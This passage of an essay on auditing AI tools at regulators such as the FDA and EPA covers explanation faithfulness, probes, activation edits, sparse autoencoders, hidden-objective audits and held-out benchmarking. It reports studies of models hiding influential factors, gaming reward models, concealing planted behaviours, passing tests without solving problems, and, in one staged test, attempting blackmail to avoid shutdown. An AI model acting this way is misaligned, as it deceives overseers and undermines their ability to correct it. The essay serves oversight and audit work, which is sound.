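They also had the models explain the same answer many times. Over 16 attempts, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once. The other two stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the question's metadata. This suggests an inexpensive check for auditors, who can run the same file repeatedly and search all the explanations for factors missing from the filed version.

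The objection is fair as a point about research methods, but it would not help an agency much. An explanation that describes the liver findings accurately but omits the sponsor's influence leaves out the part of the decision that broke the law.

To test the drug-application reader, an auditor could delete the paragraph about liver enzymes from its reasoning, or change "three patients" to "thirty," and let the model finish. If the recommendation never changes, the paragraph probably had little effect on it. This test requires editing the reasoning midway, which a vendor may not allow. If the recommendation does change, that is only partial evidence of faithfulness, because the sponsor's name could have led the model to write a harsh paragraph, which then led to the refusal. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints can influence a model's answer through its reasoning even when the text does not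 mention them.

### Predicting the model's other answers

A faithful explanation should also help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model says that it diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age, the reader should expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from data on health, business and ethics. The cases in most pairs differed in no more than two facts. Five other AI models tried to predict the second answer, first without the explanation of the first answer and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

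gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rose from 80% to 86%, the gain would be 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation was also slightly more helpful than one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The explanations therefore contain information about how the models decide, so an auditor has good reason to read them.

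But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered into the men, though its stated principle implied that it would let the car continue again.

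Most of these cases came from tables that list a few facts about each person. A drug application is far longer, so the gain might be smaller there. The FDA also cannot use an average gain to determine whether the explanation in a particular file is misleading.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

The most encouraging evidence comes from METR, a research group that tests AI models. Its paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* argues that a model's reasoning is best understood as a scratchpad. A model can act on "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so a hint test with such simple clues may reveal little about harder tasks. METR gave models very difficult math problems with clues that took some work to decipher. Among 21,272 runs in which the models could not use the clue without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the text might have omitted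 both the clue and the steps for working it out.

METR counted a text as faithful if it showed the main steps, even when it gave a false account of where the information came from. This may be enough for detecting sabotage, but not for drug review, where the source can determine whether the agency may use the information. A model could reason openly from a competitor's confidential toxicity data, describe the data as general knowledge about the class of drugs, and still meet METR's standard.

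Some parts of dossier review resemble METR's harder tasks. A model would probably need to write down intermediate results to add up the liver injuries in four trials and exclude patients who appear twice, and a reviewer could find any errors in them. But the model could favor a well-known company without any intermediate steps, just by choosing "manageable" over "serious" where either word is defensible.

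Long reasoning contains many choices of this kind. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an online essay, argues that hidden information can influence individual choices while the text remains plausible and hard to fault. The essay's overall view is reassuring, because these small nudges would not let a model carry out a complex scheme. But they are the main concern when auditing a regulator's tool.

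Searching the model's reasoning for the sponsor's name would not be enough to detect bias based on who the sponsor is. *BiasTrace* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 125,000 samples of reasoning from two small models. The strongest predictor of a stereotyped answer was overthinking, in which the model kept doubting itself and returning to the same options, rather than an openly biased remark. An auditor could check whether the model that reads drug applications doubts itself more over an unknown company's data than over the same data from a famous one.

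Automated monitors also seem to do worse on matters of judgment. METR's detector caught 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those in which it had not. When Gema and colleagues had a recent OpenAI model look for answers tailored to a user's preference, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two tests differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that it is easier to tell a copied math answer from a real solution than a tailored opinion from any other opinion.

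To test whether the sponsor effect depends on written reasoning, the auditor can repeat the paired test with the model instructed to answer immediately. If the effect is just as large, the sponsor's name can influence the recommendation without any written steps, and reading the reasoning is a poor way to detect it.

### Human reviewers' reasons

People's stated reasons can be incomplete too. A medical officer who has seen a company's earlier drugs succeed may read the liver data on its new one more generously, without noticing it or mentioning it in the review memo. In one respect the officer is harder to audit than the model, because nobody can erase the officer's memory and present the same application under another company's name. But a supervisor can question the officer, who has to defend the memo and may remember a doubt that it left out. A single model may also have the same leaning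 on every application, while leanings vary among officers.

The two sources of incomplete reasons can combine when a model writes the explanation and a person signs it. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI analyze unemployment benefit appeals and recommend rulings. A human referee would sign or revise each decision, and the state expected the time per ruling to fall from three hours to five minutes. In five minutes, a referee can see whether the reasons read well, but has little time to study the evidence and reach an independent view.

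Pasquale adds that it may be very hard to establish afterwards whether an official considered the losing side's arguments. He cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who considered "thoughtfulness audits" but doubted that anyone could easily define or verify rubber-stamping. Australian courts have required a minister to engage with the submissions personally rather than rely on a summary. American law, in Pasquale's account, places more emphasis on the explanation. That makes a fluent draft especially tempting for a US agency, but adopting one that doesn't give the real reasons for a decision could expose the agency to a claim that its stated reason was a pretext.

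### What source links prove

Source links help a reviewer catch invented or misquoted studies, but they don't show why a fact influenced the answer. In the liver case, both versions of the answer could link accurately to the same table of enzyme results, with one calling the results serious and the other calling them mild. The links would not reveal the effect of the sponsor's name.

Links also omit passages that the model read but did not cite, such as a competitor's confidential file. The auditor can find these passages in the full list of search results, then remove them and run the model again. If the recommendation changes consistently, an uncited passage was affecting it.

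### Testing a stated reason

A stated reason is a claim about the model that an auditor can test by changing the file. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) built software that runs such tests automatically when a model behaves unexpectedly. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the software renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b," the model made the error in only 1 of 30. The names had apparently misled it. Each investigation cost about $1 to $2, though one on a full drug application would cost more.

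Suppose the drug-application reader recommends refusing a drug and cites liver toxicity. The auditor runs four versions of the file 100 times each, with these invented results:

| Version of the file | Recommendations to refuse |
|---|---|
| Original, from an unknown company | 80 |
| Liver results changed to normal | 76 |
| Well-known company named as sponsor | 41 |
| Both changes | 38 |

Liver toxicity is the stated reason, but removing it barely changes the number of refusals, while changing the sponsor cuts them by about half. This is strong evidence about one application, but the auditor would need to test many more to show that the tool generally favors well-known companies.

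A stated reason can be real even if removing it doesn't change the recommendation. If the application also had a badly flawed main trial, either problem might be enough for a refusal, and correcting one would leave the other. The auditor should correct the cited problems one at a time and then all together. If the model still recommends refusal once all of them are corrected and cites new deficiencies, drug reviewers can judge whether those justify a refusal. If the new deficiencies are trivial, the model is probably generating reasons to fit a recommendation that something else produced.

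## Looking for hidden factors inside the model

Suppose the FDA responded to evidence of a sponsor effect by removing company names from every file before the drug-application reader processes it. Other details in the file could still reveal the company. An auditor can easily swap a name, but can't vary hundreds of scattered clues without rewriting the application. With white-box access, the auditor can instead check whether the model's internal activity encodes the company's identity, remove that information partway through the calculation, and see whether the recommendation changes.

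A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, and each layer reads these numbers and adds to their values. In the small models that researchers often study, the list is a few thousand numbers long. The weights are the same for every file, but the activations depend on what the model has read so far, so any trace of the sponsor's identity has to be in the activations. In the formulas below, h stands for the activations for one token at one layer.

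### What a probe can show

A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read one fact from the activations. To build one for the sponsor, the auditor runs the model on applications from well-known and unknown companies, saves the activations and labels each file. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds the weights w and the constant b that best predict the labels:

score = w · h + b

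probability that the company is well known = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the results. These weights belong to the probe, not to the model. An invented example has two activations, 2 and −1, probe weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and a constant of −1. The score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built such probes for 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a newspaper headline had appeared on the front page. They used the activations at the last token, because by then the model has read the whole text. They tested each probe on examples it had not seen. The score is the chance that the probe gives a random "yes" example a higher probability of being a "yes" than it gives a random "no" example. Guessing would score 0.5,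 and a perfect probe would score 1.

The unseen examples for the sponsor probe should come from companies that were not in the training files. Otherwise the probe may only have memorized particular companies. The two groups should also contain similar drugs, because if the well-known companies mostly make heart drugs, the probe might detect heart drugs instead of well-known companies.

A probe can also score well without having learned anything useful. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) trained slightly more complex probes to predict whether a model would give a stereotyped answer, the opposite answer or "unknown" in tests of gender bias. The probes for Qwen2.5-32B were almost always right on two sets of questions, but the model had answered "unknown" to nearly every question. The probes had too few other answers to learn from, so the researchers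 discarded those results. A probe that predicts refusals would have the same problem if the drug-application reader recommended refusing only 2% of drugs.

Most of the other probes predicted the answers well, even at layers where the model's attention wasn't especially focused on stereotyped words. So the information was present in much of the model, but probing can't show which of those layers, if any, the answer depended on. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a probe may recover information that a model encodes but doesn't use.

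This matters for the sponsor effect because a model that has read a company's name needs some record of it just to write "the sponsor submitted two trials" in its report, so a probe will probably find one. A successful probe shows only that the model represents the sponsor's identity. To show that the model uses it, the auditor has to remove it and find that the decision changes.

### Removing a fact from the calculation

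The activations for two groups of files often differ along a consistent direction, and an auditor can edit the activations along that direction while the model is running. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this for race and gender. Applied to sponsors, their method would have four steps:

1. Average the activations for files from well-known companies (m₁) and for files from unknown ones (m₂), separately at each layer.
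2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual spread, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction: c = ½ × (m₁ · u + m₂ · u).
4. Run the model on new files, moving every activation to the midpoint:

edited h = h − (h · u − c) × u

The term h · u measures an activation's position along the sponsor direction. Suppose well-known companies average 6 and unknown ones average 2. The midpoint is 4, so the edit moves files at 6.5 and 1.5 to 4. It doesn't change the parts of their activations at right angles to the sponsor direction.

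A simpler edit sets the position to zero. In this example, zero is below both groups' averages, so the edit would produce values that rarely occur in the model. Karvonen and Marks tried this first, and it left Google's Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

An edit might change a recommendation simply by damaging the model. To rule this out, the auditor can make edits of the same size in random directions, which should affect the gap between companies much less. The auditor should also check that the edited model still responds to lawful factors, for instance by giving it files with normal and abnormal liver results.

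### The hiring experiments

Of the tasks tested, the hiring decision in Karvonen and Marks's study is most like an administrative decision. A model received a resume and an employer's instructions, including a warning against discrimination, and decided whether to interview the candidate. The researchers changed the candidate's name to signal race or gender.

With simple instructions, the warnings worked, and the four open-weight models showed less than about 2 percentage points of racial bias. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as its name, location and a description of its culture from a public careers page. Mistral Small 24B then accepted Black candidates 11 points more often than White candidates with the same resumes. With the same details from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial biases of 6 to 9 points.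 Across all the tests, the differences in interview rates reached 12 points and consistently favored Black and female candidates.

The effect was hard to predict from the wording. Meta's page contained phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but the bias remained about as large when the researchers deleted them. Asking the commercial models for brief reasoning before the decision removed the bias, but the bias returned when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. None of the written justifications mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 resumes on which Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision when the demographic signal changed.

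An audit that tests the drug-application reader with a short, neutral prompt could therefore miss a sponsor effect. The FDA's real instructions might mention the agency's mission, a deadline or a policy of concentrating on serious deficiencies, and any of these could affect the result.

Karvonen and Marks then applied the internal edit to the four open-weight models. They calculated the race and gender directions from a separate set of simple, artificial scenarios, so the edit was not guaranteed to work on real resumes. It reduced the bias to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all cases. Scores on a broad test of general knowledge, used to check whether the edit harmed general ability, fell by less than half a point for two models and by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B.

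One of their experiments resembles the case of the drug files with no company names. The researchers added membership in a university alumni network to anonymous resumes. The university was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). The models favored the resumes with historically Black universities, and an edit based only on explicit signals such as names greatly reduced this bias too. The researchers acknowledge that a university also indicates prestige and region, but the success of an edit aimed at race suggests that the models were inferring race. If models infer sponsors' identities in the same way, an auditor could learn the sponsor direction from files with names and use it on files without them.

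It would be risky for an agency to use such an edit as a permanent remedy without further testing, because the remaining bias could be as large as some of the hidden effects Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan and job decisions. The hiring study also covered only two racial groups and two genders, and resumes are far shorter than drug applications.

### Sparse autoencoders

Auditors can use probes and edits only to check for factors they already suspect. A sparse autoencoder is meant to list the concepts in a model's activations without the auditor naming them first. The method assumes that models store more concepts than they have activations, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time.

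The autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a short list of active "features." Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard formulas:

features: z = f(E × h + b₁)

rebuilt activations: ĥ = D × z + b₂

training loss = average of (squared distance between h and ĥ + λ × sum of the features)

E and D are tables of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and f sets most features to zero. The first part of the loss penalizes a poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of D is the direction for one feature. People or another AI model then label the features by looking at the passages that activate them. In the model that reads drug applications, an auditor would hope to find labels such as "liver injury" but might also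 find less welcome ones, such as "large pharmaceutical company."

Labels of this kind can expose coincidences in training data. Kantamneni and colleagues built a probe from eight autoencoder features to detect the phrase "living room." One of the features was labeled "objects and materials related to scientific experiments." The probe worked better on new text after they removed features like this one.

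Across 113 datasets, probes built on autoencoder features did worse on average than simple probes built directly on the activations. The features gave no consistent advantage even where the researchers had expected them to help, which was when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled, or when the test examples differed from the training examples. An auditor who already suspects a sponsor effect should therefore start with the simple probe.

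Korznikov and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether the features are real. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and trained four leading types of autoencoder on them. All four reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones. If a small company appears in only a handful of documents, a model's feature for it would be rare, so an autoencoder could easily miss it.

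The researchers also trained autoencoders on two real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' weights at or near random values. These autoencoders did about as well as normal ones on the usual tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable their features were and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model. A convincing label for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that concept. An auditor can still get ideas from the labels, then test each one with counterfactual pairs or an edit to the model.

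### Reading words from the activations

Gurnee and colleagues introduced a different way to search without a suspect, the Jacobian lens. It translates activations into words that they make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later:

J = average of (change in the final layer's activations ÷ small change in h)

word scores = softmax(U × norm(J × h))

J is averaged over 1,000 ordinary texts, so it captures what an activation usually leads to rather than its effect in one sentence. U is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for words. Norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The auditor sees a ranked list of words for each token and layer without labeling any files.

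The lens can reveal a judgment that the model never writes down. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and ignored them in its answer. While it was reading them, the lens's top words included "fake," "injection" and "fraud." If "famous" or a company's name appeared while the drug-application model was reading a liver table with no names in it, the auditor would have good reason to investigate.

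Gurnee and colleagues also put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged situation in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 runs, but in 71% of them its written reasoning identified the situation as a test. The researchers then used the lens to remove the directions for words such as "fictional" and "scenario." After that, the model's reasoning identified the test in 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. This suggests that if a model treats companies more equally when it recognizes an audit, the auditor could remove those directions and repeat the test with paired sponsors' names.

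But a clean result from the lens would not be very reassuring, because the lens finds only concepts that fit into a single token, and many company names don't. Some decisions may also not depend on the words it can read. When the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each of many layers, Sonnet 4.5 could barely solve problems that required several unwritten steps, but it classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Choosing between "manageable" and "serious" for a liver finding may be more like classifying sentiment than solving a problem in several steps. If so, the lens might not show a sponsor's influence on that choice.

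### The hidden-objectives audit

To find out whether a search method works, researchers need to test it on a model whose hidden factor they already know. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks, Karvonen's coauthor on the hiring study, published such a test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They had taught a model that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

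Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The team that failed was the only one without access to the weights or the training data. A sample of four teams is too small to show which kind of access mattered more.

Gurnee and colleagues later examined the same model with the Jacobian lens. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared when they applied an older, simpler lens to the same activations, or when they examined a comparison model without the hidden objective. But they knew what they were looking for, and an auditor who did not might have overlooked two words in a list that also included "chat" and "assistant."

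### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made this kind of exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some versions learned the behavior from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess to the behavior.

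The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each version and use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. It repeated each investigation 16 times. These are some of its success rates:

| Tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second AI writing varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
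| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with the same help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with the same help | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Editing activations to encourage honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The best tools did not need access to the model's activations. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but slightly reduced it on models trained more strongly not to confess. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

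One of the 14 behaviors closely resembles a sponsor effect. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An agent limited to chat rarely discovered this favoritism, and none of the white-box tools helped. With a tool that had the model write messages as if it were the user, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users from Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

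An auditor could similarly ask the drug-application reader to write the opening of a typical application and see which companies it invents. This may work less well outside the benchmark, because the Anthropic users probably came from the training that planted the behavior. If a sponsor effect came from ordinary text about famous companies, it might not show up as readily in the openings the model writes.

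### Tools that work alone but don't help an auditor

Some of the tools in AuditBench produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In one case, the sparse autoencoder identified features about the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a strong clue, since the model's hidden behavior was to write code that passed the tests without solving the problem. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for that behavior.

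In other cases the agent ignored its tool. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text but had no second AI to write the prompts, it never used the tool. Tools could also mislead it. The edit that encouraged honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

Haiku 4.5 is neither the newest nor the largest model available, and a better agent might use the same tools more successfully. A human expert might also have recognized the programming clue, but human auditors can make similar mistakes, particularly when a tool gives them hundreds of plausible labels. An agency that buys an auditing tool should therefore ask both whether its output contains the right clue and how often people or agents using it reach the right conclusion.

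The agent's success also depended on how the model was trained. Across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest type of model and 22.2% of the hardest. Nobody knows which type a government AI system would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviors may be easier to find than unintended ones, because narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of the model. A sponsor effect would more likely come from millions of scattered associations between company names and praise, and might shift only a few percent of decisions.

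### Models of the size agencies use

Most of the tests above used models smaller than the commercial ones that agencies buy. Korznikov and colleagues used models with 2 billion and 8 billion weights. Karvonen and Marks tested their edit on models with 12 billion to 27 billion weights. They also measured bias in commercial models from three companies but did not edit those models. AuditBench's main results come from a model with 70 billion weights.

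The main exception is the work of Gurnee and colleagues, who read and edited the activations of several Claude models, including Opus 4.6 during Anthropic's pre-release checks. Such techniques can therefore run on a commercial model when its developer cooperates. For a version of Elsa that runs on Gemini, that developer would be Google. None of these studies examined a regulator's tool or an application as long as a drug dossier.

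### Testing the drug-application reader from inside

Suppose the auditor has obtained that access and wants to know whether removing company names solved the problem. The auditor runs the model on 400 applications without names, half from well-known companies and half from unknown ones. The model recommends refusing 30% of the first group and 42% of the second (these results are invented). The auditor can't yet conclude from this 12-point gap that the model still favors well-known companies, because unknown companies may submit weaker applications.

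The auditor first trains a probe on other nameless files. The probe scores 0.91 on companies it has not seen, so the model's activations still distinguish the two types of company. The auditor then calculates the sponsor direction from counterfactual pairs that differ only in the company's name. A direction calculated from the nameless files could include real differences in quality, which the edit would also remove.

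With the edit in place, the model recommends refusing 34% of the applications from well-known companies and 39% of those from unknown ones, which shrinks the gap from 12 points to 5. Twenty edits of the same size in random directions each leave a gap of 10 to 13 points. The edited model still reports manufacturing problems that the auditor planted in some files, so the edit has not stopped it from taking lawful factors into account.

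The auditor could report that the model infers something about the sponsor from nameless files and that this affects its recommendations. The size of a company is not a lawful ground for refusing a drug, so the FDA would have to correct the effect or explain why it does no harm. Other results would support different conclusions:

| Result | What the auditor could report | What the auditor could not report |
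|---|---|---|
| The probe succeeds, but nobody has tried an edit | The files still reveal the type of company | That this affects any recommendation |
| The edit shrinks the gap and random edits do not | The recommendations depend partly on the inferred identity | Which clue revealed it, or why a gap remains |
| The edit changes nothing | The auditor found no effect along this direction | That the sponsor has no influence by another route |
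| The probe fails | A simple formula could not read the company's identity | That the model has no record of it |

The remaining 5 points might reflect weaker applications, or information about the sponsor that the edit missed. The auditor could try more directions, but even many failed attempts would not prove that no such information was left. The auditor also could not conclude from an average over 400 files that the FDA had refused any particular company's drug unfairly.

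## Comparing decisions made with and without the model

The audit so far has measured a gap in the model's recommendations, but the agency decides whether to approve a drug. Courts generally review only the agency's final action, and by then reviewers may have corrected a sponsor effect or ignored the tool. They may also have made the effect worse, if a harsh list of faults prompted them to search an unknown company's file for more.

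The quality of the model does not predict which of these will happen. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial with physicians, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, even though the model performed well by itself. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the replies to patients that an AI tool drafted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a score did not make people's decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity in them. The FDA's REN Bench cannot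 detect such effects because it checks a model's answers, not what reviewers do with them.

### Prospective benchmarking

Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, proposed a way to measure the effect on decisions, which they call prospective benchmarking. When an agency adopts an AI tool, it sets aside a random group of cases for staff to decide without it, then compares those decisions with the assisted ones. The Patent and Trademark Office, for example, could switch off an AI search tool for a random set of trademark applications. For the invented drug-application reader, the procedure would be:

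1. A random draw assigns each new application to review with or without the model.
2. In the unassisted group, nobody on the review team sees the model's output, including supervisors.
3. Both groups follow the usual procedures and deadlines.
4. The auditor compares the approvals, the deficiencies found and the time taken, both overall and for each kind of company.

The random draw is essential. The Social Security Administration tried to evaluate a tool that groups similar disability cases by comparing branches that chose to use it with branches that refused. Engstrom and Ho object that the branches using it may have had more committed managers. The same problem would arise if the FDA compared reviewers who like Elsa with reviewers who avoid it.

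Benchmarking can reveal effects that tests of the model miss. If the model's list draws reviewers' attention to manufacturing problems, they may spend less time on the statistics and overlook a flaw there, even if every item on the list is correct. Comparing decisions made with and without the model would detect this and show whether human oversight works in practice. The agency can make this comparison without the vendor's weights or code. Engstrom and Ho add that the unassisted cases maintain staff's skills and provide fresh data for detecting when a model has gone out of date.

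The main drawback is that some cases lose any benefit the tool brings. Engstrom and Ho consider this acceptable as long as nobody knows whether the tool works. Using Elsa is also voluntary, which complicates the comparison. If half the reviewers in the assisted group never open it, the measured effect will be only about half the effect on those who do, so the auditor also needs the usage logs.

One round of benchmarking may not be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back toward their earlier habits. A benchmark from the first months would have overstated the tool's lasting effect.

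### How many applications it takes

Suppose reviewers approve 85% of applications without the model and 75% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the FDA would need this many applications in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25] ÷ (0.85 − 0.75)² = 7.84 × 0.315 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 247

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The two groups together total 494 applications. The FDA's drug center has recently approved around 50 novel drugs a year, which would mean about 60 decisions a year at an approval rate of 85%. The benchmark would therefore take about eight years, and the agency would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

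Other designs need quite different numbers:

| Design | Needed | Time at 60 applications a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half of applications reviewed without the model | 494 applications | 8 years |
| One in ten reviewed without the model | About 1,160 applications | 19 years |
| Every application reviewed twice, once each way | About 155 applications | 2.6 years |
| Half without the model, to detect a 10-point change in the gap between large and small companies | About 2,000 applications | 33 years |
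| Individual safety findings, 20 per application | About 960 findings | 10 months |

Engstrom and Ho leave open how many cases an agency should hold out. A small group seems to require less work but makes the comparison much slower. Reviewing every application twice is faster because each application serves as its own comparison, so the auditor can use McNemar's test. The figure of 155 assumes that the two teams disagree on 20% of applications. However, reviewing every application twice would double the FDA's workload, and someone would have to settle the disagreements before the deadline.

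The fourth row is the most discouraging for an audit of hidden variables. A sponsor effect may leave the overall approval rate unchanged if the model helps large companies as much as it hurts small ones. To find it, the auditor has to compare the gap between large and small companies with and without the model, which takes about four times as many applications. There are too few final approvals of novel drugs to do this.

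### Counting safety findings instead

Reviewers make many smaller judgments about each drug application, such as whether a liver result is serious. If they class 25% of safety findings as serious without the model and 15% with it, the auditor needs 247 findings in each group, the same number as for approvals. But one application might supply 20 findings, so the auditor could need fewer applications.

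Findings from the same application are not independent, because they involve the same drug and the same reviewers. If the FDA assigns whole applications to the two groups, the required number grows by this factor:

1 + (findings per application − 1) × correlation between findings

With 20 findings per application and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The benchmark then needs about 960 findings, which 48 applications would supply in under a year. With a correlation of 0.2, it needs about 2,370 findings, which would take two years to collect. The agency could estimate the correlation from past reviews before choosing a design.

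The FDA could also show the model's assessment for a randomly chosen half of the findings within each application. This removes most of the penalty for correlation, but a reviewer who has just read alarming assessments of some findings may judge the rest more harshly too, which would hide part of the model's effect.

Whichever design the FDA uses, someone who has not seen the model's output should draw up the list of findings. If the list came from the model, anything the model had left out would be missing from both groups. A change in how reviewers class findings shows that the model affects the judgments behind the decision, but it does not prove that any approval changed. The auditor can then look more closely at the few applications where those judgments were decisive.

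### Biases that people and the model share

A benchmark compares decisions made with the model to decisions made without it, so it can't detect a fault that both share. In an invented example, reviewers working alone refuse 30% of applications from well-known companies and 38% of equally good ones from unknown companies. If the figures are the same with the model, the benchmark would show no effect, even though the company's name influences decisions in both groups. A paired test of the model would still reveal its bias. To test the reviewers, the auditor could remove the company's name from some files, although experienced reviewers may identify the company from the drug.

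The human group can also become more like the model over time. Engstrom and Ho warn that staff who are used to a tool's warnings may look for the same problems when it is switched off. Close agreement between the groups would then be misleading. Engstrom and Ho suggest including people who did the work for a long time before the tool arrived, which gets harder each year.

Reviewers may also have a stake in the result. Someone worried about losing work to AI might review the unassisted cases with unusual care, while an AI enthusiast might take less care than usual. Engstrom and Ho recommend reviewing in teams, which makes it harder for one person to distort the outcome. They also point out that extra care may uncover errors, which the agency can then correct.

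The auditor shouldn't assume the unassisted decisions are right. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), a study of selecting papers for literature reviews, found that disagreements with language models exposed human mistakes that could have lost relevant evidence. If approvals fall from 85% to 75% with the model, the model may be helping reviewers find real defects. Experts who don't know which decision was assisted should examine the disputed cases before anyone calls the difference a bias.

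### Emissions rules, where there is only one decision

Engstrom and Ho's examples come from agencies that handle many similar cases. The EPA, however, issues one emissions limit for new turbines of a given type, and it can't randomly assign half the country to a limit that staff set without the model. Waiting for the next turbine rule would add only one more decision to compare, probably made under a different administration with different priorities. There are three reasonable substitutes, though none is as good as a random comparison.

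**Two teams can draft a limit from the same record.** One uses the invented gas-turbine model, and the other uses only the measurements and engineering studies. If the team with the model proposes 9 parts per million and the other proposes 5 (invented figures), the EPA has to find out why. The difference might come from the people, so it would help to have a third team that also works without the model. If the two unassisted teams proposed 5 and 8, the assisted team's 9 would not be surprising. The unassisted teams should search for evidence themselves, since an AI search may already have left something out of a shared file. Even without a statistical result, the EPA can compare the drafts to see which alternatives and objections one team considered and another missed.

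**Staff can redo a random sample of comment summaries by hand.** Suppose the EPA receives 20,000 comments, and people who haven't seen the AI's summaries write their own for 300 of them. If comparing the two sets reveals no serious error by the AI, the auditor can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. That still allows for as many as 200 mishandled comments. The sample is also unlikely to include a single decisive objection, because each comment has only a 1.5% chance of being chosen. The auditor should draw extra comments where a mistake would matter most, such as long technical submissions that the tool filed under "general opposition."

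**The EPA can test the method on past rules.** Analysts could fit the gas-turbine model only to measurements from before an earlier rule, then compare its estimate with what later turbines achieved. Errors that consistently favored one company's turbines would suggest that ownership, or a proxy for it, was affecting the estimate. This works less well for a language model, whose training data may include the final rule and the lawsuits over it. Measured emissions are a better benchmark than the old limit, which reflects the politics and prices of its time. But the limit will have influenced those emissions too, by affecting which equipment companies installed.

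### Whether experts catch a model's errors

Published experiments on drug reviewers using AI would best predict what FDA staff will do. But the nearest detailed evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have planted errors in AI advice to see whether physicians noticed.

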